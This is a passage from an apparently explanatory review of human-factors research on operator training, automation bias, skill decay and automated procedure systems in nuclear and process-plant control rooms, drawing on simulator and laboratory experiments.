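| Displayed a diagnosis | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 | Better |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 | Better |
| Also carried out the actions once the student approved | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse |

While the aids were right, almost every first repair order was correct in the groups that had one, compared with 91 percent in the group without, and students with an aid found the work less demanding. The aid that carried out the actions kept the oxygen steadier. It also led to faster diagnoses, even though all three aids displayed the same diagnosis at the same moment, because students who used it accepted the diagnosis sooner. For the hardest faults, these students also tended to skip the part of the check that required changing a setting, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of acting on the system.

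When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. With groups this small, the difference between five errors in one group and seven in another is not evidence that one kind of aid misleads people more than another.

The fifth block measured return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does a task by hand after the automation that did it has failed or been switched off. The students diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster, so two hours with an aid had not harmed their ability to reason about faults. Students whose aid had left oxygen control to them got better at doing it by hand with practice, but those whose aid had done it for them did not. The effect was weak, and the researchers established it statistically by combining the two less automated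 groups and comparing them with the third. It is better described as missed practice than as skill decay, since two hours is too short to forget much.

Not all earlier work agrees. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Lorenz and others, using essentially the same task, in which people with the most automated aid did better after a complete failure. That aid acted on its own unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time, and people used the wait to check the diagnosis. A built-in pause may matter as much as the division of labour, although the difference in time pressure makes the 2002 result hard to interpret.

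### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other seven had skipped checks. The timing of the clicks suggests that the 11 did not notice the readings conflicted with the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, as people do when something does not fit, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

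Manzey and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out whether these people had ignored the contradiction or never noticed it. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid, stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same 88 students, that each had first passed a 45-minute test of managing faults without the aid, so the students knew how to do the job.

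Of the eleven students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had left out necessary checks. Four others had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly. Three of these four recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the screen had shown a much lower flow. Only one student had seen the contradiction, remembered it and followed the aid anyway. Four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings.

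Bainbridge's observation that people can write down numbers without taking them in therefore has some experimental support, though from a handful of people. This is a problem for any rule that makes operators confirm an AI's output and sign for it, because a log would have recorded those four students' checks as complete. A better rule might require operators to state the reading before the AI's diagnosis appears, but these experiments did not test that.

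The same experiment tested how long seeing the aid fail affects students' behavior. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In the final test, 2 of these 44 followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen one before. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who saw the early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92 percent. Students who saw the early failure rated their trust in the aid, on a ten-point scale, much lower afterward. Their trust recovered over the following correct diagnoses, but they did not check less as it rose.

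This is encouraging, and it qualifies the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias. Warnings alone did little in Berlin, where every student had received one, but direct experience of a failure did more. However, the difference between the groups comes down to seven people. The longest interval between the early failure and the test was also about two hours, whereas a reactor operator might have to remember the lesson from one training session to the next.

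The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final failure. They expected more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but they found five errors in the first case and six in the second. A longer run of success within an afternoon did not make people more careless, but the experiment did not test whether several years of success would.

### Routine gains and losses at failure

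*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Pooling their results gives a better estimate of effects that a single small experiment could easily miss or exaggerate. On the paper's scale, the degree of automation rises when the machine does more within one stage of a task, as when an alarm names the fault instead of only sounding, or when it takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action or carrying it out. The meta-analysis examined how this degree related to routine performance, performance when the automation failed, and workload.

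Johnson (2025) summarises the finding that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of what the system was doing and worse at recovering from a failure. An engineer who compares two designs only while both are working will therefore tend to prefer the more automated one, even though it leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails.

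The Berlin experiment with 56 students allows a rough calculation of what the trade-off is worth. When the aid was right, students with an aid ordered the correct repair first almost 100 percent of the time, and students without one 91 percent, a gain of 9 points. When the aid was wrong, 57 percent of students with an aid got it right compared with 93 percent of those without, a loss of 36 points. If p is the share of diagnoses that are wrong, the aid increases the number of correct repairs as long as

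9 × (1 − p) > 36 × p,

which is true when p is below 0.2. The aid could be wrong almost one time in five and still be worth having.

That result depends on treating every wrong repair as equally harmful. Suppose an AI tends to go wrong when the plant is in an unusual state, so that a mistake made on its bad advice does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The aid is then worth having only if fewer than about 1 in 400 of its diagnoses are wrong. These figures are only an illustration, because real people would grow more wary of an aid that failed often. But they show why the people running a plant should want to know when an AI fails as well as how often.

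Researchers dispute how far the pooled result applies to a power station. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another automation researcher, Kaber, doubted that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from interactions that a small simulation does not contain. They preferred to study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they found. Their objection does not undermine the 18 experiments' findings about the tasks they used, but it does mean that somebody has to test the trade-off with licensed crews before relying on it in a control room.

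### Trust and confidence in one's own skill

In AutoCAMS the researchers decided when people had an aid, but operators often have some choice about when to switch an automatic controller off. John Lee and Neville Moray studied that choice in two papers (1992 and 1994), using a simulated pasteurisation plant whose parts people could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. People generally left the controller on when they trusted it more than their own manual skill and took over when they trusted themselves more, although some leaned towards manual control regardless.

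Two hypothetical operators both rate their trust in a controller at 7 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 5 and the other rates his at 3. After the controller makes a mistake, both lower their trust to 4. She takes over because she now rates the controller below her own skill. He leaves it running, although he trusts it no more than she does. The numbers are invented, but a drop like this is realistic, since Manzey and colleagues note from the 1992 study that a single failure can cut trust considerably.

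An operator with task-limited knowledge might leave an AI he doubts in charge of a function because he has never run the function himself. That reluctance to take over may do no harm if his training includes a reliable way to stop safely. An operator with full but unpractised knowledge could take over with more confidence than skill. Lee and Moray's result suggests that training should keep operators' confidence in line with their ability, which requires them to perform the task occasionally and see how well they do.

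Trust is still an unreliable predictor of what an individual will do. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that use is difficult to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance* supports their conclusion.

In an earlier experiment on highly automated work, Griffiths and colleagues found that people took over more slowly when their trust was above its usual level. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports no such effect of trust. It found that more engaged participants responded faster when they took over, and that participants with a higher workload were less accurate. The workload finding is hard to reconcile with Young and Stanton's idea that people do worse because they have had too little to do.

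### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers have begun to test AI decision support on similar tasks. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 participants were chemical engineering master's students and some staff who knew the process. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87. The first group had a basic control room. The second also had a filter for less important alarms, the third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both and an AI decision support system. Adding one aid at a time lets the researchers separate the effect of the AI from that of the better displays that would probably come with it.

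Each participant faced three faults in the plant or its conventional controls. In the easiest, an automatic pressure controller failed and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a cooling fault could have overheated the reactor, and alarms filled the screen. The participant had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes until a field operator could fix the fault.

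Even the simpler forms of support helped in some cases. Filtering the alarms reduced errors in the overheating scenario, where an error meant letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, but had no detectable effect on errors in the two easier scenarios. On-screen procedures helped people set the nitrogen valve sooner after the pressure controller failed. If a plant installed an AI along with a new alarm system, people could easily credit the AI with an improvement that came from the alarm system.

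### From students to reactor crews

The experiments establish cause and effect well, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and knew the correct diagnosis for every fault. They are much weaker evidence of how often a reactor crew would make the same mistakes. Across closely related versions of AutoCAMS, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 12 to 74 percent. If modest changes in procedure can change the share that much, no single value can be applied to a control room.

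Some laboratory conditions probably help participants perform better than operators would. An AutoCAMS fault occurred every six or seven minutes, which kept participants alert and in practice. An operator whose reactor is running at steady full power may work many shifts without diagnosing a serious fault. Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects of automation usually develop over months and years, and that their weak return-to-manual result may underestimate the loss of manual performance in real work.

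Other features of the experiments probably make people look worse at checking than a reactor crew would be. The students had a day or so of practice, worked alone and had little to lose. A licensed crew has years of experience, written procedures and colleagues who can question a diagnosis. Its main readings are usually in view, whereas an AutoCAMS participant had to click for each one. These advantages may not be enough to prevent errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

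These experiments bear on the choice between full and task-limited knowledge because the Berlin students had learned to diagnose every fault in their small plant. Almost everyone who worked without an aid identified the fault that misled 18 of the 42 students who had one. Knowing the plant was therefore not enough to make people check the aid properly. But nobody received a narrower course, so the experiments cannot show how much worse people would do without that knowledge. A student who had never learned what the nitrogen flow should be could not have told from looking at it that the aid was wrong.

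## Laboratory experiments on what operators need to know and how fast they forget it

The Berlin students all took the same course, so the differences between them came mainly from the aids they used. Other researchers kept the equipment the same and varied what people learned about it. They then asked those people to diagnose faults, including some that nobody had practised, where wider knowledge should matter most.

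### Theory, diagnostic rules or neither

In the 1970s the psychologist Keith Duncan and his colleagues trained people to find faults in a chemical plant. *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986) describes what appears to be the experiment that Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan published in 1977. A "no story" group went straight to practice. A "theory" group first heard a simplified account of how the plant worked, including what went in and came out, how the product flowed and what the control loops did. A "rules" group heard the same account and also practised using six rules for tracking down a fault.

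Most of the rules would apply to almost any plant. Under one rule, trainees first had to find the general area of the failure, and under another, they had to look there for valves in unexpected positions. If a vessel was too full and its outflow was too low, either the pump had failed or a valve had stuck closed, so a trainee who found the valves in order should suspect the pump. Two rules were specific to this plant. For example, a failure in the heat-exchange system disturbed only column A, while a failure in the reactor disturbed columns A and B.

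The rules group did best on faults that the trainees had not practised. Goodstein wrote that theory without the rules "had some effect". But the National Research Council's *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988) lists the 1977 experiment among several that found no benefit from theory. Both descriptions could be right if the theory group scored a little higher than the group with no explanation, but not by enough to rule out chance.

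The experiment shows only that the rules added something to the theory, not that they can replace it, because every group that learned the rules also heard the theory. The rule about the two columns is itself plant knowledge that somebody had worked out beforehand. A trainee who knew only the theory would have had to work it out while the alarms were showing.

### Principles and procedures

Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, separated the two kinds of instruction more cleanly. They used PLANT, a simulated factory in which fluid flows through tanks connected by valves. Participants had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. Everyone received minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, one also learned procedures for operating the plant, one learned principles describing how its parts affect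 each other over time, and one learned both.

The groups with procedures kept the plant steadier, but the instructions made no difference to how much the groups produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. A written test at the end showed that the groups did know different things, so it is hard to attribute the lack of difference to people not having learned the principles.

Billman, Catrambone and colleagues (2018) hypothesized that people training for technical work need to learn how principles and procedures fit together when nobody can fully anticipate their future tasks. But *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (Morris, 1983), a dissertation that seems to report the same PLANT experiment, describes a group that learned principles, procedures and how they were related. That group did no better than the others on unfamiliar events. Morris recommended putting effort into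 good procedures, teaching theory sparingly, and helping operators use the knowledge they already have.

Hockey, Sauer and Wastell obtained a more favourable result for theory in 2007. They compared knowledge-based with rule-based guidance in a simulated process and tested the effects of task changes and stressful conditions. According to the summary by Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, people who had gained an in-depth understanding of the system coped better with new faults on several measures and could explain the system better.

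These two experiments conflict, and the reason is not obvious. Sauer and colleagues describe knowledge-based training as teaching how particular valves, controls and pressures affect each other, much as a designer understands them but in less detail. Knowledge tied to the parts that people handle may be easier to use than general principles. The PLANT experiment may also have failed to detect a modest benefit. Reasoning about causes takes concentration, however, and Sauer and colleagues worry that noise or other stress may leave people with too little of it.

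### Why theory can be hard to use

Sauer and colleagues point out that people generally find it harder to reason from effects back to causes, as in diagnosing a fault, than from causes to effects, as in controlling a process. A course on theory might explain that the level in a tank rises when its outlet valve closes. But an operator who sees the level rise has to consider the valve, the pump, the flow into the tank and the gauge. The operator needs to know what each of these does, but that is not enough to work out where to look first.

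People can also explain a process without being able to run it. Finnish researchers who contributed to Goodstein's volume cited work by Broadbent and Aston in which verbal knowledge of a process did not seem to make people better at operating it. Conversely, a rule can help people control a process without explaining anything about it. In a 1989 experiment by Stanley and others, which Sauer and colleagues describe, participants who learned to always choose a setting halfway between the current production level and the target did better than people who weren't given this rule.

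Bainbridge had argued that knowledge of a process develops only through use, but practice alone has limits as well. Drawing on work by Brehmer and by Wagenaar and Keren, the Finnish researchers argued that people do not pick up complex relationships spontaneously from experience and need some idea of what they are supposed to be learning.

Goodstein distinguishes two ways of searching for a fault, which require different knowledge. In a symptomatic search, the operator compares the pattern of readings with those of known faults. This can be very quick, but it can fail when the fault is new or when two faults occur together. In a topographic search, the operator checks whether each part of the plant is behaving normally until the fault is narrowed down to a small area. This takes many more readings, but it depends on knowing the plant's normal state and how its parts are connected, so an unknown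 fault is less likely to mislead the operator.

William Rouse, who co-authored the PLANT experiment, gave an example of a rule for this kind of search: if the output of X is bad, X depends on Y and Z, and Y is working, then check Z. The rule works for a car or a reactor, but only if the operator knows that X depends on Y and Z. Knowing how the parts of a plant depend on each other may therefore help more with an unfamiliar fault than knowing the plant's physics.

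An operator with task-limited knowledge understands only part of the plant. Suppose Z is a cooling-water supply outside that part. An operator who knows that Z exists can still hand the problem over after finding that Y works, but to one who knows only about Y, there will seem to be nothing left to check.

### Rules of thumb for trainee operators

Most of these experiments examined either diagnosis or control, but Sauer and colleagues tested whether rules of thumb would help people who had to do both. They recruited 39 trainee operators, aged 16 to 22, from Swiss chemical companies. The trainees used CAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system from the same family as the one used in the Berlin experiments, but without an automated diagnostic aid.

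The 39 trainees each spent about four hours learning the system, following procedures and practising five faults. During this time, 19 of them spent 25 minutes on six rules of thumb, such as "Beware confusing one fault state with another!" and "Take action even if the situation is unfamiliar!" The other 20 heard how the European space programme selects astronauts. All had a printed fault-finding guide.

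The 70-minute test took place a week later. It included three practised faults, three new ones of similar difficulty and two complex ones that the trainees could not repair. During the complex faults, the obvious control also did not work. If the cabin became too warm, for example, the trainee could not switch on the cooler and had to bring in more cold nitrogen instead.

| | Learned the rules of thumb | Did not learn them |
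|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Control failures, practised faults | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Control failures, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Fatigue, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 53.6 | 36.7 |

The rules made diagnosis more accurate, about equally for practised and new faults. But trainees who had learned them controlled the system less well during new and complex faults, and they felt more tired. There is weaker evidence that they were also slower to acknowledge alarms and more likely to forget a routine log entry. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, since those for diagnosis encouraged reflection and those for control encouraged action. The rules for control may also have been too vague, which would fit the PLANT experiment, where definite operating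 procedures did make control steadier.

Learning the rules did not improve the trainees' understanding of the system. They averaged 9.6 out of 21 on a questionnaire, and the others averaged 10.4. So people can get better at diagnosing a plant without getting better at explaining it. The PLANT participants could also learn principles and still not improve at diagnosis.

A training manager should be careful with the comparison. The trainees did not have to remember the rules, which were on a card beside the screen, on posters and on a large projection on the wall. And the control group learned nothing useful while the others were learning the rules. Sauer and colleagues acknowledge that the control group might have done better if it had spent that time on extra practice. A plant with limited training time would have to choose between teaching the rules and giving more practice.

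### Diagnostic rules for reactor crews

Goodstein describes how a Nordic research programme had already tried diagnostic rules on working reactor crews. The trial involved 59 operators in 14 crews from two nearly identical pressurized water reactors at Ringhals, Sweden. Three crews helped write the rules. Of the other eleven, six took a five-hour course on them and five did not. All eleven then faced three disturbances on a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant.

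The twelve rules included marking out the affected area, checking that important readings were correct, and mentally going through the course of events before suggesting a cause. The power company and the training centre had asked for only general rules, because they feared that crews might confuse specific ones with their operating instructions.

One disturbance closely resembled a ruptured steam generator tube, but the actual fault was a spray valve that had opened by mistake in the pressurizer, the vessel that maintains pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit. A crew that only matched symptoms could easily have chosen the procedure for a ruptured tube, which would not have helped. If the crew understood why a ruptured tube produces those symptoms, they could have checked for other signs of one, such as radioactivity in the steam.

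The course did not substantially change the crews' performance, but the operators liked it. Of those who had taken it, 58 percent had the rules in mind during the tests, and 95 percent of these found them helpful. Goodstein's volume treats these opinions as the main result and calls five hours completely inadequate for teaching such methods. Five hours may be too short, but with only eleven crews the trial would also have missed anything short of a large effect. The trial offers little support for the course, and the operators' approval shows that satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether training works.

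A companion study at the Loviisa plant in Finland examined the errors trained crews make when they face harder faults. The researchers compared each crew's actions with an ideal sequence prepared by an instructor, then discussed the causes of any errors with the crew. In a fairly simple steam leak, they attributed 34 percent of the causes to knowledge and control of actions. In a more complicated break in a steam generator, that share was 55 percent, while the share attributed to procedures fell from 30 to 17 percent.

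This does not necessarily mean that crews need more knowledge as faults become more complex, because the category combined gaps in knowledge with delays and poor supervision, which more theory might not fix. In the hardest phase of the steam generator break, when crews had to lower pressure and temperature together to keep the water from boiling, half the errors were failures to control actions, mainly delays and lack of supervision. A third were failures of cooperation, usually because the crew had no common strategy.

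### How fast people forget

A week after their course, the Swiss trainees who had not learned the rules of thumb misdiagnosed almost half the faults they had practised. Nobody had tested them on the day of the course, so the researchers could not tell how much they had forgotten and how much they had never learned. To measure skill decay, the loss of skill or knowledge through lack of use, researchers have to test people at the end of training and again after a period without practice.

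Studies of forgetting use different scales. To compare them, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. The same calculation works for the difference between two groups. In the Swiss experiment, the two groups' overall rates of wrong diagnosis were 37.0 and 53.3 percent, and the standard deviation within each group was about 22 percentage points, so the effect size is 16.3 / 22, or about 0.7.

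In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 such results from 53 articles. The average loss was about 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training, but about 1.4 after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person whose score fell by 1.4 would score lower than about 92 percent of the group did at the end of training. People lost cognitive skills, which operators need to diagnose rare faults, faster than physical ones.

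The average covers many kinds of task, and some people remember a complex one much better than it suggests. In 2000 Sauer, Hockey and Wastell reported an experiment that retested 17 people eight months after extensive training on CAMS, with no practice in between. Their performance had not declined in general. Their thorough initial training may have protected them, although with so few people a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. Whether that training had taught procedures or a deeper understanding of the system made little difference to how well they controlled it.

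Operators keep learning on the job between training courses, and Goodstein warns that they can forget rules for rare events or confuse them with the rules they develop for familiar ones. A refresher that only repeats the procedure for a ruptured tube might do little about such confusion. Practising the rupture and the faulty spray valve together would probably be more useful, because operators would have to tell them apart.

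The form of the refresher also matters because what the PLANT participants had learned showed in their written answers but not in their diagnoses of unfamiliar failures. A crew could therefore keep passing written examinations while its ability to diagnose faults declined. Morris recommended that both training and assessment include experience with the real or simulated process as well as verbal content.

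The faster operators forget, the less knowledge a crew can maintain. As an invented example, suppose operators can handle 95 percent of the faults in a subject after a training session and must never fall below 80 percent. If they lose 2 percent of their remaining ability each month, they need another session after about eight and a half months, because 0.95 × 0.98^8.5 = 0.80. With time for twenty sessions a year, the crew can keep up fourteen subjects. If they lose 4 percent a month, they need a session about every four months and can keep up only seven.

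On these figures, if a plant taught its crews fourteen subjects when they could maintain only seven, some of that knowledge would fall below the standard. This is the strongest argument that the evidence on memory provides for task-limited training. But nobody can calculate how many subjects crews can really maintain without measuring how fast reactor operators forget each kind of knowledge. Practising one fault may also maintain knowledge that helps with another, and repeated refreshers may slow forgetting. A single refresher interval for all subjects would be convenient to administer but almost certainly too long for some skills and needlessly short for others.

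### How much of the plant to teach

After Three Mile Island, some US regulatory staff proposed requiring control-room operators to have engineering degrees. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered the proposal in a 1988 report. The few laboratory studies had found no benefit from theory, even though more knowledge seemed certain to help, since a plant can fail in more ways than there is time to train for. Operators who had taken degrees also reported that the courses were largely irrelevant to their work.

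The National Research Council called the laboratory evidence inconclusive because nobody had made clear what "theoretical knowledge" meant. The theory operators need to run a plant differs from the theory engineers use to analyse it, and engineering courses did not usually teach fault diagnosis. The council therefore wanted research on the content of these courses before regulators made degrees compulsory. It also called for studies in the nuclear industry itself on whether to teach principles or procedures, and on how well retraining works for rarely performed tasks.

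The experiment with Swiss trainees, published twenty years later, answered a small part of the first question for beginners running a simulated spacecraft, but it did not follow them beyond a week.

A larger problem with applying these experiments to reactor operators is that they compared kinds of knowledge, such as theory and rules, whereas full and task-limited training differ in how much of the plant they cover. Everyone in the chemical plant, PLANT and CAMS experiments dealt with the whole simulated plant. Nobody learned only two of the five CAMS subsystems and then faced a fault that had started in a third. The disappointing results for theory are therefore not evidence that operators can safely know less of the plant.

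Some of the successful rules depended on broad knowledge. To use the rule about columns A and B, a trainee had to look at both columns and understand which parts of the plant affected them, so an operator responsible only for column A could not have applied it. The results support teaching the whole plant through connections, typical symptoms and practice at finding faults, and spending less time on theory that operators never have to use.

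The findings are more favorable to narrow training for tasks that operators perform regularly. Procedures made control steadier in PLANT, and adding principles had no measurable benefit. If an AI system left operators with a few well-defined tasks and a reliable way to hand over everything else, clear procedures and frequent practice might be enough. The safety of that arrangement would depend on the handover, which the experiments did not test.

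The small size of the plants also limits what one can conclude. A person can learn the outline of CAMS in an afternoon and see its main features on one screen. Knowledge of how a reactor's systems interact could be more useful, but it would also be harder to remember.

A direct test would train one group of operators on the whole plant and another, for the same number of hours, only on its own functions and when to hand them over. Both groups would then face faults that began inside and outside those functions, immediately after training and again a year later. The National Research Council recommended several of these elements in 1988, including tests on familiar and novel situations and repeated measurements to track skill loss.

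## Simulator studies with licensed reactor crews

Researchers can get closer to a real control room by testing licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Much of this work comes from the Halden Project, an international research programme in Norway with its own experimental control room. Because the operators in these studies had already learned the whole plant, the results show how fully trained people handle more automation, but not how much of that training they could do without.

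### An automated procedure and a stuck valve

The 2014 meta-analysis found that, in simpler tasks, automation eases routine work but leaves people less aware and worse at handling failures. Researchers call this pattern the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether it also appears among licensed crews.

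Eight crews of three operators used a computerised procedure system, which displays instructions on a screen and can carry out some of them. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one manually and three with increasing degrees of automation. The data appear to come from a 2002 experiment, so the results concern conventional automation, not AI.

Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. During the test one relief valve stuck open, and the crew could stop the flow by closing a second valve, called a block valve. A disturbance such as a steam leak or the loss of a condenser cooling pump then made the relief system operate again. Later the reactor shut down automatically, and the same valve caused trouble a third time. If the crew was slow to close the block valve, the reactor lost coolant and its temperature fell too fast. Crews varied in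 whether they thought to close the block valve and how soon they did it, even after meeting the same kind of fault in an earlier scenario.

The degree of automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they dealt with the fault. Their situation awareness, or understanding of what is happening and likely to happen next, improved as automation increased, although it had been predicted to decline.

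*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides that seems to describe the same experiment, adds that the operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures as the automation did more. This result did fit the trade-off. In their 2020 paper, Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to measured performance than to these reports, and advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

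### The dispute over the experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that the trade-off concerns failures of the automation, whereas in this experiment a valve had failed. A system that helps crews manage faults could well help them manage a stuck valve, so it is not surprising that more automation did no harm. A better test would have the procedure system stop working without warning or recommend a wrong step.

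The Halden researchers disagreed about what counts as a failure. The stuck valve did stop the automation, which could not go on to the next step until the valve closed. From the operators' point of view, the help ended when they needed it. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), the same two researchers argued that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and used three aviation events to challenge narrow definitions. One was the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009. The automatic throttle worked as designed, but a faulty altimeter reading led it to reduce engine power as if the aircraft were about to touch down.

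An AI controller could fail in the same way if a sensor gave it a false reading. To recognise this, an operator would need to know which measurements the AI uses and what else in the plant could show that one was wrong. The two researchers have questioned whether training based mainly on following procedures prepares crews to solve such problems, although they say training is not their field. Their doubt supports the case for broader knowledge, but they have not tested it.

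The measure of situation awareness was also controversial. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspected that the score partly reflected general knowledge of the system. General knowledge is less of a problem when comparing the four conditions, because the same operators worked under all of them.

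The timing of the questions matters more, because an operator who worked out the fault ten minutes too late could still answer correctly at the end. The Halden researchers replied that stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions can disturb the work, and that the operators had to keep the valve in mind throughout. Even so, the score cannot show whether the operators understood the fault in time to act.

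Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough. For a rough calculation, suppose every crew works under two degrees of automation, and the true average difference between the two conditions is half the standard deviation of that difference across crews. An ordinary statistical test with eight crews would detect the difference only about 23 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 34 crews, or 102 people at three operators per crew, and few research programmes can borrow that many from working plants.

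The Halden researchers later added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94 percent. Power depends on the size of effect the researchers are looking for, so the result makes a large loss of performance less likely but does not rule out a small one, which could matter in a severe accident.

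The experiment did not measure routine performance either, so it could not test the benefit that the trade-off predicts. Wickens and colleagues considered the question open, while *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the reply from Halden, argued that evidence for the trade-off in complex work was lacking. The result is best read narrowly, as showing that automating more of a procedure did not cause a large, visible loss among eight fully trained crews when a plant component failed. It provides much less reassurance about a procedure system that gives wrong instructions.

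### Three other experiments

In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed three other experiments. The 2009 experiment came closest to the role people now propose for AI. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and watched for ordinary deviations, while the operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers expected the operators to lose track of what the plant was doing. A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have done so, and the researchers compared these judgements with performance scores, recordings and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts had examined them, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

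This result is encouraging, but the experiment was exploratory and also varied displays, staffing and scenario difficulty. The crews had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. People tend to watch an unfamiliar machine closely, so the crews might have checked the automation less after a few uneventful years.

A French experiment in 2002 found that participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. It found no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance when something failed. The experiment is weak evidence about crews because most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The slides mention this as a possible explanation for the results, yet their final comparison lists the participants as licensed operators.

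The third reanalysis raises a more basic problem with how automation was measured. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting from records of which controllers, interlocks, protection equipment and automatic sequences had operated. They also counted how often, and for how long, people had done the work by hand instead. They could give a scenario almost any rating, depending on the formula they chose.

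The degree of automation is clear in a laboratory, where a researcher switches a single aid on or off. It is harder to define in a plant, because many automatic devices work at once and an operator may be busy with one system while another runs automatically. A regulator who allowed narrower training above a certain degree of automation would need a definition that two inspectors could apply with the same result. It might be more practical to list the functions the AI performs and ask what the crew must do if each one stops or goes wrong.

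### When the procedure system is wrong

Wickens and his colleagues wanted a test in which the aid itself fails, and a 2018 simulator study by Taylor and others came close to this. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes the study in a review of computerised procedures. It concerned the procedure system of the AP1000, a recent pressurized water reactor design. This system uses plant data to check whether the conditions for each step are met, and it keeps the crew's place in the procedure. The researchers made it assess steps wrongly, lose the crew's place or fail altogether, so that the operators had to go back to paper.

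The operators always checked the steps themselves, whatever the system indicated, but they sometimes failed to notice that the system was wrong. When the place-keeping stopped, some could not remember which step they had reached. According to Fernandes and colleagues, a wrong indication can be especially hard to detect when it agrees with what the operator expects. Similarly, some students in the Berlin experiments opened the right readings but failed to see that the readings contradicted the aid.

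Plant knowledge could therefore lead operators to check some readings more and others less. An operator who understands the plant knows roughly what a reading should be, and is more likely to question one that does not fit. But if a false reading does fit, the same expectation may make the operator less likely to check it. More teaching about the plant would probably help operators catch errors that look odd, but not necessarily plausible ones.

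Crews in working plants have had similar difficulties. Four French N4 reactors, which started up in the late 1990s, have a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues report that crews found its logic hard to understand and showed signs of relying on it too much, accepting its recommendation when they were in doubt.

Another Halden study bears more directly on the value of broad knowledge. In 2017 Massaiu and Holmgren examined how crews handled complex emergencies with extra help from an experienced technical specialist, a digital tool that displayed the purpose of the procedure, or both. They looked at adaptations, which are deliberate actions not called for by the current procedure step. Fernandes and colleagues recount that 67 percent of these adaptations had positive consequences, and take this as confirmation that operators' engineering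 expertise matters in accidents that require crews to adapt.

The figure supports the case for full plant knowledge, because an operator who knows only the procedure has no sound basis for departing from it. It does not establish how much knowledge is necessary, since a third of the adaptations had no positive consequence and some of the successful ones may have needed only a modest understanding of the plant. It also leaves open whether every operator needs the expertise or one specialist in the room is enough.

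### Smaller crews

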